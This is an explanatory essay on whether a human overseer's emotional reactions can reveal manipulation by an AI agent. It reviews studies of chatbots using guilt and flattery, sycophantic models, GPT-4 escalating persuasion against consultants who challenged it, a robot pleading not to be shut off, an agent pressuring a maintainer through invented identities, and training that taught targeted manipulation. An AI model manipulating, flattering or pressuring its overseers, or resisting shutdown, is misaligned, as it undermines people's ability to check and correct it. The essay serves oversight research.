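The best evidence that people sometimes feel manipulation comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 1,200 times to chatbots on six of these apps. On five of them, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user talking, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon. Replies on the sixth, a wellness app, used none.

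The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. One group received a friendly farewell, and each of the other five received a different tactic copied from the apps. All five tactics kept people in the chat longer. After the friendly farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. With the least effective tactic, in which the chatbot begged people not to leave because it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

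Some people were angry. In a statistical analysis, anger accounted for part of the increase in messages and words but not the increase in time, which suggests short bursts of complaint. Guilt and enjoyment accounted for none of it. Two of the researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a tactic. They found discomfort or pushback in 14.8 percent of them, and in about a third of those where the chatbot had pretended to grab the user by the arm. Three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and many kept replying out of politeness.

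These people resemble the fraud victims who suspected a scam and paid anyway. They correctly felt that something was wrong but continued the conversation. A reviewer who sends the agent an irritated answer likewise gives it another turn to argue. The comparison is limited, because staying a minute longer in a chat does almost no harm, while approving bad code may do a great deal. Part of the effect may also be ordinary politeness, since most of the tactics left something to answer, while the friendly farewell closed the conversation.

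The most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, worked mainly through curiosity, and only 4.1 percent of the people who replied to it reacted negatively. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the messages without having chatted. When asked, they rated this one as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them any more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. An overseer could also treat curiosity as a warning sign, but this would produce a huge number of false alarms, because any interesting report makes its reader curious.

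Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes a month-long trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 3,500 people talked with AI systems that sought a relationship with them to varying degrees. They came to want more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less.

### How often do models use urgency and emotional blackmail?

Companion apps make money by keeping people talking, so they may use emotional tactics more than an agent at work would. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of situations, including shopping, career choices and disputes over rules. They gave 13 models a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Each model held 1,000 four-turn conversations with another language model playing the user, and an AI judge scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics.

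False urgency and emotional blackmail (threatening people with bad consequences to make them give in) both averaged below 1. Three tactics averaged above 3: flattery and excessive sympathy, pretending to share the user's aims, and posing as neutral while steering the user. Flattery and sympathy arouse a pleasant feeling, and the other two tactics are designed to arouse none.

These scores measure intensity, so we can't tell from them how often each tactic occurred. An average of 0.5 for false urgency could come from a score of 5 in one conversation out of ten or a score of 1 in every second conversation. The judge was told to look for subtle manipulation and not to give zeros lightly. This makes the low scores for urgency more convincing, but it may have inflated the scores for subtler tactics. The judge's total scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.46).

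In one result from simulated users, emotional blackmail was the tactic most strongly linked to giving in, with a correlation of −0.81 between its score and a measure of the user's resistance. This conflicts with the finding by Akbulut and colleagues that guilt and fear were associated with less success. The evidence from real people deserves more weight. The researchers who ran the simulation had told the model playing the user to waver 30 to 60 percent of the time when the assistant hit a weakness, so some of the giving in was scripted, and the same judge scored both the tactics and the resistance. Gausen argues more generally that automated tests can show what a model tries but cannot measure its effect on people, which depends on who they are and what they already think.

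CogManip is more useful for seeing when models use each tactic. In the early turns, models tended to redefine the issue or echo the user's views. They fabricated facts and claimed false authority most often in the middle, and used emotional blackmail mainly towards the end. This fits the suggestion that models turn to guilt after other arguments have failed, but a model could also follow this sequence with a user who wasn't resisting.

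The amount of pressure also varied with the model and its instructions. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to push harder for a particular outcome, its emotional blackmail score rose by 0.36, and when they told it to respect the user's autonomy, the score fell by 1.03. The same instructions barely changed how well simulated users resisted GPT-5.4. An overseer who has learned how one agent behaves under pressure can't assume the next will behave the same way.

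If agents at work use tactics in the same order, an overseer's feelings will be least useful at the first message, when a manipulative agent is still relying on framing and facts. Those feelings may become more useful after the overseer says no. An honest agent with a real emergency would also press harder after a refusal, but it should be able to add new information, such as the server records, whereas an agent that has run out of arguments can only add pressure.

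## Why is flattery hard to notice?

In the CogManip simulations, models flattered users and offered excessive sympathy far more often than they hurried or threatened them. An AI system is sycophantic if it agrees with, praises or validates its user beyond what the facts warrant. It doesn't need a hidden goal to do this, because training can reward a model for giving answers people like. An agent might assure a reviewer that their hasty approval was wise even if it wasn't trying to get bad code approved.

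### How models learn to agree

Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers. Later, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence of sycophancy in AI assistants. The researchers tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more favourable feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution when users said they liked it or had written it, and harsher feedback when users said they disliked it. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake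 on 98 percent of questions.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. People were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. In another test, crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected a misconception and a well-written one that endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The misconceptions belonged to an imaginary user, so the crowdworkers made these mistakes without anyone flattering them.

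More recent research suggests that human ratings are only part of the explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. Training on preferences increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers.

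AI systems that grade answers in place of people can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose desirable-sounding values that seemed likely to cause this, and had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training a small model on such criteria made it slightly more sycophantic than training it on criteria for the opposite values.

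Sycophancy varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, messages in which invented users made false or doubtful claims. Inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent of answers for one model to 47.88 percent for another. These are no longer the newest models, but an overseer who switches agents could still go from one that almost never flatters to one that often does.

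### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case in which people had opposing feelings about a sycophantic model. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

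By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, the automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgments, even when the numbers look good.

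This is some of the best support for treating a feeling as evidence, since the testers were uneasy about a real problem that the measurements missed. But the testers were specialists who could compare the new version with earlier ones, and they worried about its tone and style without identifying the problem as sycophancy. The trial users mostly enjoyed the new version. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless.

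### What flattery does to people's judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who received endorsement were more convinced that they had been in the right, scoring 1.04 points higher on a seven-point scale (roughly 5.2 compared with 4.2). They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply.

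The flattered participants rated the quality of the answers 9 to 15 percent higher and trusted the model more. Many of them described a model that echoed their views as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, flattery influenced people more if they considered the adviser objective. A reviewer who wants an independent second opinion may therefore mistake an agent's agreement for one.

Cheng and colleagues also compared warm, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones and found no significant difference in how right people thought they were. An overseer looking for gushing language could easily miss a dry sentence confirming that their analysis is correct. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence.

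The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. This makes it unclear how much the flattery raised people's confidence and how much the criticism lowered it. The experiments also used personal disputes, and a reviewer may be less attached to an opinion about login code than to the belief that they treated a friend fairly.

Praise can affect people even when they know it is empty. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattered group felt better and thought more highly of the computer than the group with generic feedback, although they knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise. With so few participants, the experiment could have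 missed a moderate difference between the effects of flattery and sincere praise.

The marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied flattery with an obvious sales motive. HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they worked, describes one study in which 55 students read a leaflet in which a fictional department store blatantly flattered them. The researchers recorded the students' instant reactions and more considered opinions, then asked about the store again three days later. In a summary quoted in Improbable Research's *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), they explain that people discounted the compliments but kept their favourable first reaction alongside the more sceptical judgment. According to the American Marketing Association, which published the research in 2010, the first reaction had the greater influence.

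A reviewer could recognise an agent's compliment as flattery, dismiss it, and still judge the agent's next change more favourably. This failure differs from the one in the fraud interviews, where people doubted an offer and gambled on it anyway.

### Satisfaction as a warning sign

Praise and agreement probably cause mild satisfaction more often than excitement. Being agreed with can feel like being understood, or like having been right. This claim rests partly on everyday experience, because Cheng and colleagues don't report in their main text how aroused people were. But in their live conversations, the flattered group rated the answers only 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. Someone who had only one conversation, and so nothing to compare it to, would hardly notice such a small difference. Overseers told to watch for arousal would miss most flattery of this kind.

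If overseers treated pleasure as a warning too, they would suspect every deserved compliment and every correct answer that confirmed their view. If Fogg and Nass's participants are typical, sincere and insincere praise feel much the same, so pleasure would be about equally likely in response to either (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

Warmth is also too common in AI systems' answers to be a strong sign of sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with people who had answered the same requests for personal advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76 percent of cases and the people in 22 percent. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers from such a model are sycophantic. Even if all 20 are warm, so are 56 of the other 80, a false alarm rate of 70 percent. Warmth would then be only about 1.4 times as likely in a sycophantic answer as in any other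 (a likelihood ratio of 1.4). Agents that review code are presumably less effusive, so a compliment from one would be more informative.

Automated tests of sycophancy have the same difficulty. In an experiment in *FIGS* (2026), an automated scorer that looked for validation flagged both good and sycophantic replies, although they differed in whether they accepted the user's framing of the situation. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed the sycophancy test, but most failed to give users the acknowledgement their situation warranted. An overseer who demanded coldness from an agent would likewise remove the compliments without learning whether the agent had good reasons for agreeing.

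### Asking the same question from the other side

An overseer could instead test whether the agent's agreement follows the overseer's own stated view, which doesn't require the overseer to feel anything. In the login case, the reviewer might write, "I think this change is safe to approve. Do you agree?" and then, in a separate conversation, ask the same question with "unsafe" in place of "safe". If the agent agrees both times, its agreement contains no information about the code.

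*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used this method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model. On seven of 25 topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, the model mostly agreed with whichever side the user took, averaging 93 percent agreement. It had a stable preference for books over films, agreeing 90 percent of the time that books are better and usually rejecting the opposite claim. Without the reversed question, this preference would have looked equally sycophantic. The model agreed with plainly false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6 percent of the time.

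Buchan's results also illustrate the danger of simply discouraging agreement. When he altered the model's internal activity to make it less agreeable, it agreed less with opinions that tend to draw flattery, but it also became 20 percent less likely to endorse correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. An overseer who learns to distrust all agreement would similarly shift their response bias and reject some of the agent's sound advice.

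Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran a similar test on newer models. They used 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit, each told once by the person Reddit users had cleared and once from the point of view of the person at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3 percent of disputes through its programming interface and in 43 percent through its chat app.

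These figures limit how much evidence a favourable verdict can provide. Through the programming interface, the model told people at fault that they had done nothing wrong at least 82.3 percent of the time. Even if it always cleared innocent people, the likelihood ratio of "you are not at fault" could be at most 1/0.823, or about 1.2. In the chat app, the limit would be about 2.3. Across the four models in the study, though, chat apps were generally more sycophantic, so overseers should test an agent in the form they use.

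The reversed question can mislead. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's opinion may be real evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be reasoning correctly. For example, a reviewer who calls a code change unsafe may know something about the server that the agent doesn't. It therefore helps to compare the reasons in the two answers. If the agent says in one conversation that the new code fails to check passwords and in the other that it checks them thoroughly, deference to expertise hardly justifies the contradiction. The two versions of the question should also be worded alike, because *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models respond quite differently to a question and an assertion.

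Memory can also spoil the comparison. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average, and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. An agent that has worked with a reviewer for months may have a record of what they usually think. It could agree with the recorded opinion in both conversations and appear to have a stable view of its own. The reviewer should run the test without saved memory, or have a colleague run it.

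A more serious limitation is that the test detects only deference to the user. An agent with a hidden goal of getting the change approved would call the change safe whatever the reviewer said, so it would pass. The test is also little help with praise that isn't tied to an opinion, such as the agent telling the reviewer it chose them for their judgment.

Overseers can avoid some flattery by asking for the agent's assessment before revealing their own. How they express a view may also matter. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 percent from those who seemed open to it.

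### Many small agreements

Flattery may do more harm over a long series of conversations than in any one of them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to explore how people come to hold outlandish beliefs with great confidence after talking to chatbots for a long time. For example, Eugene Torres, an accountant, started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

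The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. They start out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, they express an opinion, choosing each side with probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of favouring the truth. When it is impartial, it reports one at random, and when it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just expressed, even if it has to make something up. Chandra and colleagues varied π, the probability that the chatbot is sycophantic in a given round, and ran 10,000 conversations for each value.

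A user who trusts the chatbot treats each report as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One report moves them only from 50 to 60 percent confidence, but the ratios multiply. Twelve more reports for the false claim than against it raise the odds to about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²), which is more than the 99 to 1 needed for 99 percent confidence. Each report also makes the user more likely to voice the same opinion in the next round, and so to receive more support for it.

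Simulated users almost never became 99 percent sure of the false claim when the chatbot was impartial. They became that sure significantly more often when the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, π, was only 0.1, and half the time when it was 1. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made this less common but didn't prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how sycophantic it was. These users did much better, but they still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. If the chatbot was more sycophantic than that, they could detect it. A chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous to them than one that made facts up, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

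The simulated people have no feelings, so the simulation can't show whether real people would notice anything. It does show that an overseer who reasons perfectly about what they are told could still go badly wrong, even if no single message deserved a strong reaction. Real people may do worse. Chat records show that Torres eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, but he continued to spiral.

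In other respects, the simulation overstates the risk to overseers. The simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot, whereas a reviewer can read the code, run tests and find out whether earlier approvals caused problems. The harm also depends on the user stating an opinion in every round. When Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user thought, it misled trusting users less often than the sycophantic one, because its errors didn't build on the user's own. A reviewer can avoid much of this feedback loop by withholding their opinion until the agent has given its assessment.

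## What happens when the person checking an AI system is pressed by it?

A reviewer who waits for the agent's assessment before giving an opinion still has to question that assessment if it looks wrong. Few people in the experiments on AI persuasion were asked to find the system's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from management consultants who tried to check the work of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

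### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues describe a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees wrote a memo to a fictional company's chief executive, recommending one of its three clothing brands for investment. They received interview notes and business data about the brands, and could use GPT-4 to help. Some questioned the model's analysis by checking its facts, pointing out inconsistencies or arguing for a different answer. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the model stuck to its recommendation and defended it more intensely the harder the consultants pushed.

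Accounts of the study differ on its size. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports a sample of 244 consultants, while Walsh reports 72. Both figures could be correct if 244 people used GPT-4 for the task and 72 of them tried to validate its output. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in AI use, counts 132 attempts at validation, an average of about 1.8 for each of the 72.

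Walsh also mentions 4,339 prompts, apparently all from the 72, but they more likely came from all 244 consultants, at about 18 each. Fortune (2026) gives a total of nearly 5,000 interactions for the whole group, so if the 72 wrote all 4,339 prompts, they averaged about 60 each and the other 172 only about four. The more likely reading still doesn't explain why the two totals differ. On that reading, only about 3 percent of prompts were challenges, and seven in ten consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the chat, though some of them may have checked its work in other ways.

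When a consultant first questioned the analysis, GPT-4 typically replied with more statistics and information to support its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency. After further questions, its replies used a wider mix of claims to credibility, restated arguments and friendly rapport. In one reply, the model wrote "I apologize for the confusion" and then blamed the consultant, adding that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". In others, it agreed with the objection ("You are correct in your assessment") but did not change its recommendation.

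In the login case, the reviewer might ask why the new code no longer checks for expired passwords. The agent sends several pages about recent attacks on payment services. When the reviewer asks again, the agent apologises for being unclear and praises their vigilance. The reviewer now has more to read and feels better about the agent, but still doesn't know why the check is gone.

The emotional part of this sequence is soothing, which makes it as hard to notice as other flattery. Randazzo also told Walsh that people may accept the output because they are persuaded "or just simply beaten down enough". Feeling worn down is the opposite of arousal, and none of the anti-fraud campaigns behind the rule warn people about it.

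### The reviewer's doubt came first

The apologies and praise came after a consultant had already noticed a figure that looked wrong or an argument that didn't hold together. That was better evidence than any feeling the reply might produce. An overseer who waited to feel flattered before checking the analysis would have started later than one who acted on the original doubt. In the CogManip simulations, models used emotional blackmail mainly towards the end of a conversation, which suggests a similar order.

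However, the consultant study examined how GPT-4 responded to challenges, so a challenge was bound to come first. GPT-4 may also have apologised to consultants and complimented them when they had not challenged it. Checking this would require counting apologies and compliments in its replies to ordinary requests too.

The evidence for the later stages also comes from few people. If all 72 consultants made at least one of the 132 attempts, only 60 were repeats, so at most 30 people can have challenged the model three or more times. The evidence is therefore stronger for the first stage, in which GPT-4 answered doubt with more data, than for the final stage, in which it mixed tactics, unless a single "attempt" could include several challenges.

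In *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, Ferrazzi and Smith advise companies to watch for answers that become longer or more confident under scrutiny, and for reassurance that appears just when a user objects. This comes close to treating the escalation itself as a sign that the answer is wrong. Reassurance that appears only after an objection is probably a reaction to it, but the timing doesn't show whether the objection was right.

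Skills4Good AI says that GPT-4 escalated all 132 times consultants challenged its answers. If that is true and some of those answers were sound, escalation didn't help distinguish sound answers from flawed ones. The hit rate and the false alarm rate would both be 100 percent, for a likelihood ratio of 1. The true ratio may be higher, because Skills4Good AI sells a course and has reason to present the pattern as universal. But nobody seems to have compared GPT-4's reactions to mistaken and correct objections, so the ratio is unknown.

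The study also weakens a test that seemed promising in the login case: whether the agent responds to a refusal with new information or only with more pressure. GPT-4 responded with plenty of new information. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' article, warns that large volumes of unrequested analysis could overwhelm people and lead them to override their expert judgment. New information counts in the agent's favour only if it answers the objection and the overseer can confirm it without relying on the agent. Server records showing an attack in progress would meet that standard, but industry-wide statistics on attacks wouldn't, even if accurate.

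### How far the study can be trusted

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, is unimpressed by the study. He points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023, doubts that the task had a correct answer, and says that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. He adds that language models imitate people, who often justify an answer when told to "validate" it.

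His doubt about the task is easier to answer. Walsh, in an article on the wider group of 244 consultants, says the researchers scored each memo partly on whether its recommendation was correct, so they at least had a right answer in mind. They had chosen the task because they expected GPT-4 to do badly on it, and in the original experiment, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. This suggests that the model misled people, but not that its replies to challenges were the cause. Most of the consultants never challenged it, and its first answer may have been enough to mislead them.

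The researchers also scored the memos on persuasiveness, so consultants had good reason to ask GPT-4 for persuasive writing. Some of the salesmanship in its replies may have been what they asked for. That would not justify salesmanship in an agent's report on a code change.

Downes's objection about validation is stronger for some exchanges than for others. Asking a model to justify its suggestion invites a defence, and many of the consultants did ask for clarification or justification. But if a consultant showed that a figure was wrong, a helpful model should have reconsidered the conclusion that depended on it. An overseer can avoid some of the ambiguity by asking what would make the recommendation wrong instead of asking the model to support it.

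A more basic limitation is that the researchers analysed conversations and didn't measure what the consultants felt. They classified "You are correct in your assessment" as an appeal to emotion because of its wording, but a consultant who read it may have felt pleased, irritated or nothing. The study therefore shows that an AI system can use emotional language with someone checking its work, but not that the person will feel anything.

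Nobody seems to have repeated the study with a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer research often finds the opposite problem, that models give in too easily to pushback. University of Arizona News (2026) reports on an assessment of seven generative AI models that gave way to misinformed pressure and argument during conversations. Claude 1.3 similarly tended to admit to mistakes it hadn't made. A model may defend a bad analysis or abandon a good one, depending on its training and on how the overseer phrases the objection, so whether it backs down is poor evidence about whether the analysis is right.

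Newer models can also pressure reviewers. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test, the agent used invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, so the pressure seemed to come from other people. A reviewer who had learned to be wary of an agent's own messages might not have been wary of these.

### Overseers who don't argue

If an overseer's own doubt is the earliest useful signal, it matters whether they follow it up. Research by Geoff Tomaino and his colleagues suggests that people may be less inclined to follow up a doubt with an AI system than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant.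 In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade everyone of the opposite of their original view.

Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed, pre-programmed ones. Tomaino's explanation is that participants saw little point in arguing with something they thought they couldn't persuade, and that people who don't argue back are more open to the other side.

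This might partly explain why so few consultants challenged GPT-4, although they may have found its analysis convincing or been short of time. The experiments concerned matters of taste, where there was little to check and nothing depended on the answer. An overseer also doesn't need to persuade the agent, because a reviewer who silently rejects a bad change has done the job properly.

Reviewers who don't bother to argue with an agent may also not bother to think of objections. Putting an objection into words forces a reviewer to say what is wrong, even if the agent never reads it. Reviewers could therefore write down their objections for themselves or a colleague, so that the agent can't respond with statistics and compliments.

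People may also notice the agent's persuasion but regard it as normal. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked 34 people to compare manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. They often recognised manipulation from cues such as exaggerated agreement or biased framing, but sometimes took the same behaviour for ordinary help. This is a particular problem in cases like the consultants', because people expect long answers, apologies and reassurance from a diligent assistant.

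### Robots that asked to stay on

An overseer must sometimes shut a system down, and a plea to keep it running might arouse pity, which praise or extra data would not. Two experiments tested how people respond when they can switch a robot off and it objects.

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play a game with a cat-faced robot that behaved either intelligently or stupidly, and either agreeably or disagreeably. Each person was then asked to switch the robot off with a dial while it begged to stay on. People hesitated for about 35 seconds before switching off an intelligent, agreeable robot, roughly three times as long as with an unintelligent, disagreeable one. Because every robot begged, the experiment could measure how the robot's earlier behaviour affected hesitation, but not how much the begging added.

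Horstmann and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond when a robot begs. In their experiment in Germany, 85 people each worked with a small humanoid robot that was either sociable or businesslike. The researchers then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot pleaded with 43 of them not to switch it off, saying it was afraid it would not come on again, and stayed silent with the others.

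Business Insider's *People in a new study struggled to turn off a robot* reports that 13 of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on. That is 30 percent, though with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 45 percent. The other 30 switched it off but took about twice as long on average as people whose robot had said nothing. One participant explained, "I somehow felt sorry for him". Others said the robot had asked them not to switch it off, or they were afraid of doing something wrong.

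People hesitated longest when the plea came from a robot that had been businesslike rather than friendly. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. The same might be true of a coding agent that has produced only dry reports for months. But people who had worked with the businesslike robot liked it less and felt less stress after switching it off, so their longer hesitation may have come more from confusion than from pity.

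The participants in these experiments had a robot with a face, a body and a voice in front of them, while most overseers only read text. The participants were also volunteers who were allowed to leave the robot on, not employees with a duty to stop it. The experiments show that a scripted plea can make people hesitate and sometimes change what they do, but not how often a trained operator would give in to a written plea.

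### Was the compassion a mistake?

Horstmann and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendency to treat machines as social partners. They conclude, in a passage that ZME Science quotes, that the objection led people to treat the robot "rather as a real person than just a machine". They also write that people apply social rules to media "mindlessly", a description that Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* repeats. On this view, compassion for the robot was an error because people were responding to a recording of distress that the robot did not feel.

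But some of the participants' reasons were reasonable and didn't depend on believing that the robot has feelings. A robot that says it may not come on again could be correctly warning of a fault, and a visitor to a laboratory is right to be careful with other people's machines. Someone unsure what the researchers want may also reasonably do nothing.

Even a participant moved purely by pity could defend leaving the robot on. Suppose they thought there was a tiny chance, q, that switching it off would do it harm of size H, while leaving it on would have a downside of size c. Leaving it on is the better choice if qH is greater than c. In the experiment c was close to zero, because the researchers had made switching off optional and leaving the robot running for another ten minutes hurt nobody. Almost any real suspicion that the robot had an inner life would therefore have justified leaving it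 on.

The flaw in this defence is that anyone who spares a robot because it might have feelings should spare the silent robots too. The researchers had written the plea in advance, and the robot would have delivered it whether or not it could feel fear, so the plea was no evidence of fear (its likelihood ratio was 1) and should not have changed q. Participants didn't know about the script, and among people a cry of fear is usually good evidence of fear, so it was reasonable for them to wonder for a moment. Once they remembered that someone had programmed the robot to speak, they had little reason to treat its plea differently from its silence.

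An overseer's case differs mainly in how much harm a delay can do. If an agent is sending customers' data to a stranger, leaving it on for ten minutes could seriously harm people who have no say in the decision. An overseer who takes the welfare of AI systems seriously can still stop the agent and keep a copy of it, then decide more calmly later what to do with it. Pity could affect that later decision without delaying the shutdown.

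Pity made the participants pause, but they had no records to consult and nobody to ask, so the extra seconds gave them no better basis for deciding. A reviewer who stops in alarm and then only rereads the agent's message is in much the same position.

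## How much should a feeling of alarm change an overseer's estimate?

A reviewer doesn't have time to read the server's records or ask a colleague about every message. Whether alarm justifies a check depends on how likely manipulation is when the reviewer feels alarmed, and on how much is at stake. Nobody seems to have measured the rates needed to estimate that likelihood for overseers, so any calculation has to start from invented figures.

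### What alarm adds

Suppose 2 percent of an agent's messages are manipulative, and a reviewer feels strong alarm at 30 percent of those and at 10 percent of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is 3. Out of 10,000 messages, the reviewer feels alarmed at 60 of the 200 manipulative ones and 980 of the 9,800 honest ones. The probability that an alarming message is manipulative is therefore 60/1,040, or about 5.8 percent. That is almost triple the original 2 percent, but 94 percent of the alarms are still false.

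A quicker method is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 2 percent is odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 49, which is a probability of 3 in 52, or about 6 percent.

Staying calm changes the estimate much less than feeling alarm does. Of the 8,960 messages that leave the reviewer calm, 140 are manipulative, or about 1.6 percent. That is only slightly below the original 2 percent, because most manipulative messages in this example cause no alarm.

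If 20 percent of the messages were manipulative, alarm would raise the probability to about 43 percent and calm would lower it to about 16 percent. Alarm is equally strong evidence at any rate of manipulation, but the resulting probability depends on that rate. So a reviewer needs some idea of how often this agent manipulates people, and its average record can be misleading. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users, as few as 2 percent of whom rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful advice to those users and behave properly with the rest. Someone in the vulnerable group would face far more manipulation than the average suggests, and other people's good experiences would be no reassurance.

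A likelihood ratio of 3 is probably too high for a feeling. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, a study of email, people threw away 66 percent of phishing messages and 22 percent of genuine ones, which is also a ratio of 3. But they could use anything they noticed in the message, not just a feeling. Those who did better on phishing emails also tended to do worse on genuine ones (a correlation of −0.29), so some of them were probably just more suspicious. The trigger version of the rule recommends asking for more information, but people did so for only 8 percent of phishing emails and 7 percent of genuine ones.

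Reducing false alarms does more to make alarm informative than catching more manipulation does. If the reviewer in the first example felt alarmed at every manipulative message, the chance that an alarming message was manipulative would still be only 17 percent. If they still felt alarmed at only 30 percent of manipulative messages, but at just 1 percent of honest ones, the chance would be 38 percent. Axelsson (1999) similarly argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that when attacks are rare, the false alarm rate is what limits software that detects break-ins to computer systems.

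### When alarm should change the decision

Let C be the cost of a check and L the average loss it would prevent if the message is manipulative. L should account for checks that miss the problem and for manipulative messages that accompany harmless code. If p is the probability that the message is manipulative, a check is worth making when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

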